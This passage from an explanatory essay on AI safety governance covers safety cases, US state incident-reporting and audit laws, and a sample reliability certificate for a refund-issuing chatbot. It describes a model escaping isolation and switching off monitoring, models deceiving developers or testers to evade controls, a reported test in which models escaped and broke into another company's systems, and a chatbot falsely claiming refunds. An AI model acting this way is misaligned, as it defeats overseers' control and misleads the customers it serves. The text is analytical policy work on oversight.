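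OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

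Combining several protections can make the argument much stronger, but only if they fail independently. If isolation fails in one of every 100 escape attempts and monitoring misses one in ten, both would fail together in one of every 1,000 attempts if the failures were independent. But a model that gets out of isolation might then switch off the monitoring, and both would fail in close to one of every 100 attempts. A good safety case would have to show why the model couldn't switch it off.

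A safety case can also just record what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people generally assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying. The engineers treated that record as proof and looked less carefully for the faults it could not rule out. Paying an outsider to look for flaws in the argument is a partial remedy.

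### Incident reports and audits

Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
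|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Lawsuits by private individuals under the act | Not expressly ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The last row is based on a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. Dog law relies much more on victims' lawsuits, which also help put a dog's history on record.

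All three acts define what they cover by traits comparable to a dog's breed. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, however it behaves. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A computing threshold is a crude guide to danger, but crossing it mostly brings paperwork, so false alarms do far less harm than they do under a breed ban.

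The definition of an incident is narrow. SB 53 covers four kinds.

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means a single incident in which the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.
3. The developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed.
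4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. This spares developers from reporting every successful test, but the state may not find out when a model deceives its testers in one.

Most of the failures described in earlier sections would not qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from isolation during a test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous, only the fourth kind could apply, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is like a town recording dog attacks only when somebody ends up in hospital. OpenAI published a report on the episode anyway. According to 日本時事新聞,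 its policy is to investigate any breach of its safeguards, even a harmless one, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication.

Reports to California are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymise the incidents and combine them. Researchers will not be able to tell which model failed or how much people had used it, so they will not be able to use the summary to estimate any model's failure rate.

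Illinois goes further by requiring audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to state officials. The auditor must have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published framework. This is like checking that a shelter ran its behaviour test exactly as written, when the test may still miss most of the dogs that bite. The commitments in a framework are therefore crucial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

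Some outsiders now examine the models as well as the paperwork. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. These assessors could answer questions that a compliance audit does not cover, but OpenAI takes part voluntarily and can presumably stop.

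### A sample certificate

A buyer can't tell from a certificate that reads only "safe" what the developer tested. The certificate below is for an invented model, Tern 3, which answers customers of an online shop and can issue refunds. Its developer replayed conversations from the previous version, Tern 2, and had Tern 3 write one reply in each.

| Line | Entry | Can the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
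| Behaviour covered | Telling a customer that it has issued a refund when it has not | Yes, if the developer publishes its grading instructions |
| Conditions sampled | Random sample of Tern 2's conversations from July to September 2026, in English and Spanish | Yes |
| Number of trials | 600,000 replies; a grader flagged 900, staff read them all and found no real failure | Yes |
| Grader's sensitivity | 75% (it caught 150 of 200 planted failures) | Partly, since natural failures may be harder to spot |
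| Upper bound | 7 failures per million replies, with 95% confidence | Only for conversations like those sampled, and only if the line above is right |
| Known triggers | The refund software times out (12 failures in 400 targeted trials) | Yes for this trigger, but there may be others |
| Restrictions on use | Refunds of up to $100; after a time-out, a person takes over | Yes, if the developer has tested the handover |
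| Events that void the certificate | Retraining; new standing instructions, tools or languages; time-outs in more than one conversation in 10,000; ten or more detected failures in a million replies | Partly, since nobody can list every change that matters |

The rule of three, corrected for failures the grader misses, gives an upper bound of 3 / (0.75 × 600,000), or about 7 in a million. If the grader caught only 20% of natural failures, the bound would be 25 in a million.

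The bound needs the other lines because the known trigger, a time-out in the refund software, can become more common. Time-outs occurred in six of the 600,000 replays, or one in 100,000. With a 3% failure rate after a time-out, they would cause about 0.3 failures per million replies, well within the bound. If the refund software malfunctioned and 1% of conversations timed out, the same model would fail 300 times per million, over 40 times the bound. The handover to a person is meant to prevent these failures, and the limit on time-outs requires the developer to reassess the model if conditions change.

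The threshold of ten detected failures also comes from the bound. If Tern 3 failed at the highest rate the certificate allows, and monitoring after release caught 75% of failures, staff would detect about five failures in every million replies. They would detect ten or more in a million replies only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the true rate is above the bound.

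The certificate doesn't cover other kinds of misbehaviour, and the evidence could not support extending it to them. Tern 3 might never lie about refunds and still insult customers or reveal their addresses. Each of these behaviours would need its own definition, grader and bound, though the developer could reuse the same 600,000 replies.

Current law requires only parts of such a document. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and must publish a new report when it substantially modifies the model. The developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But the act does not require developers to state how many trials they ran or how high the failure rate could still be.
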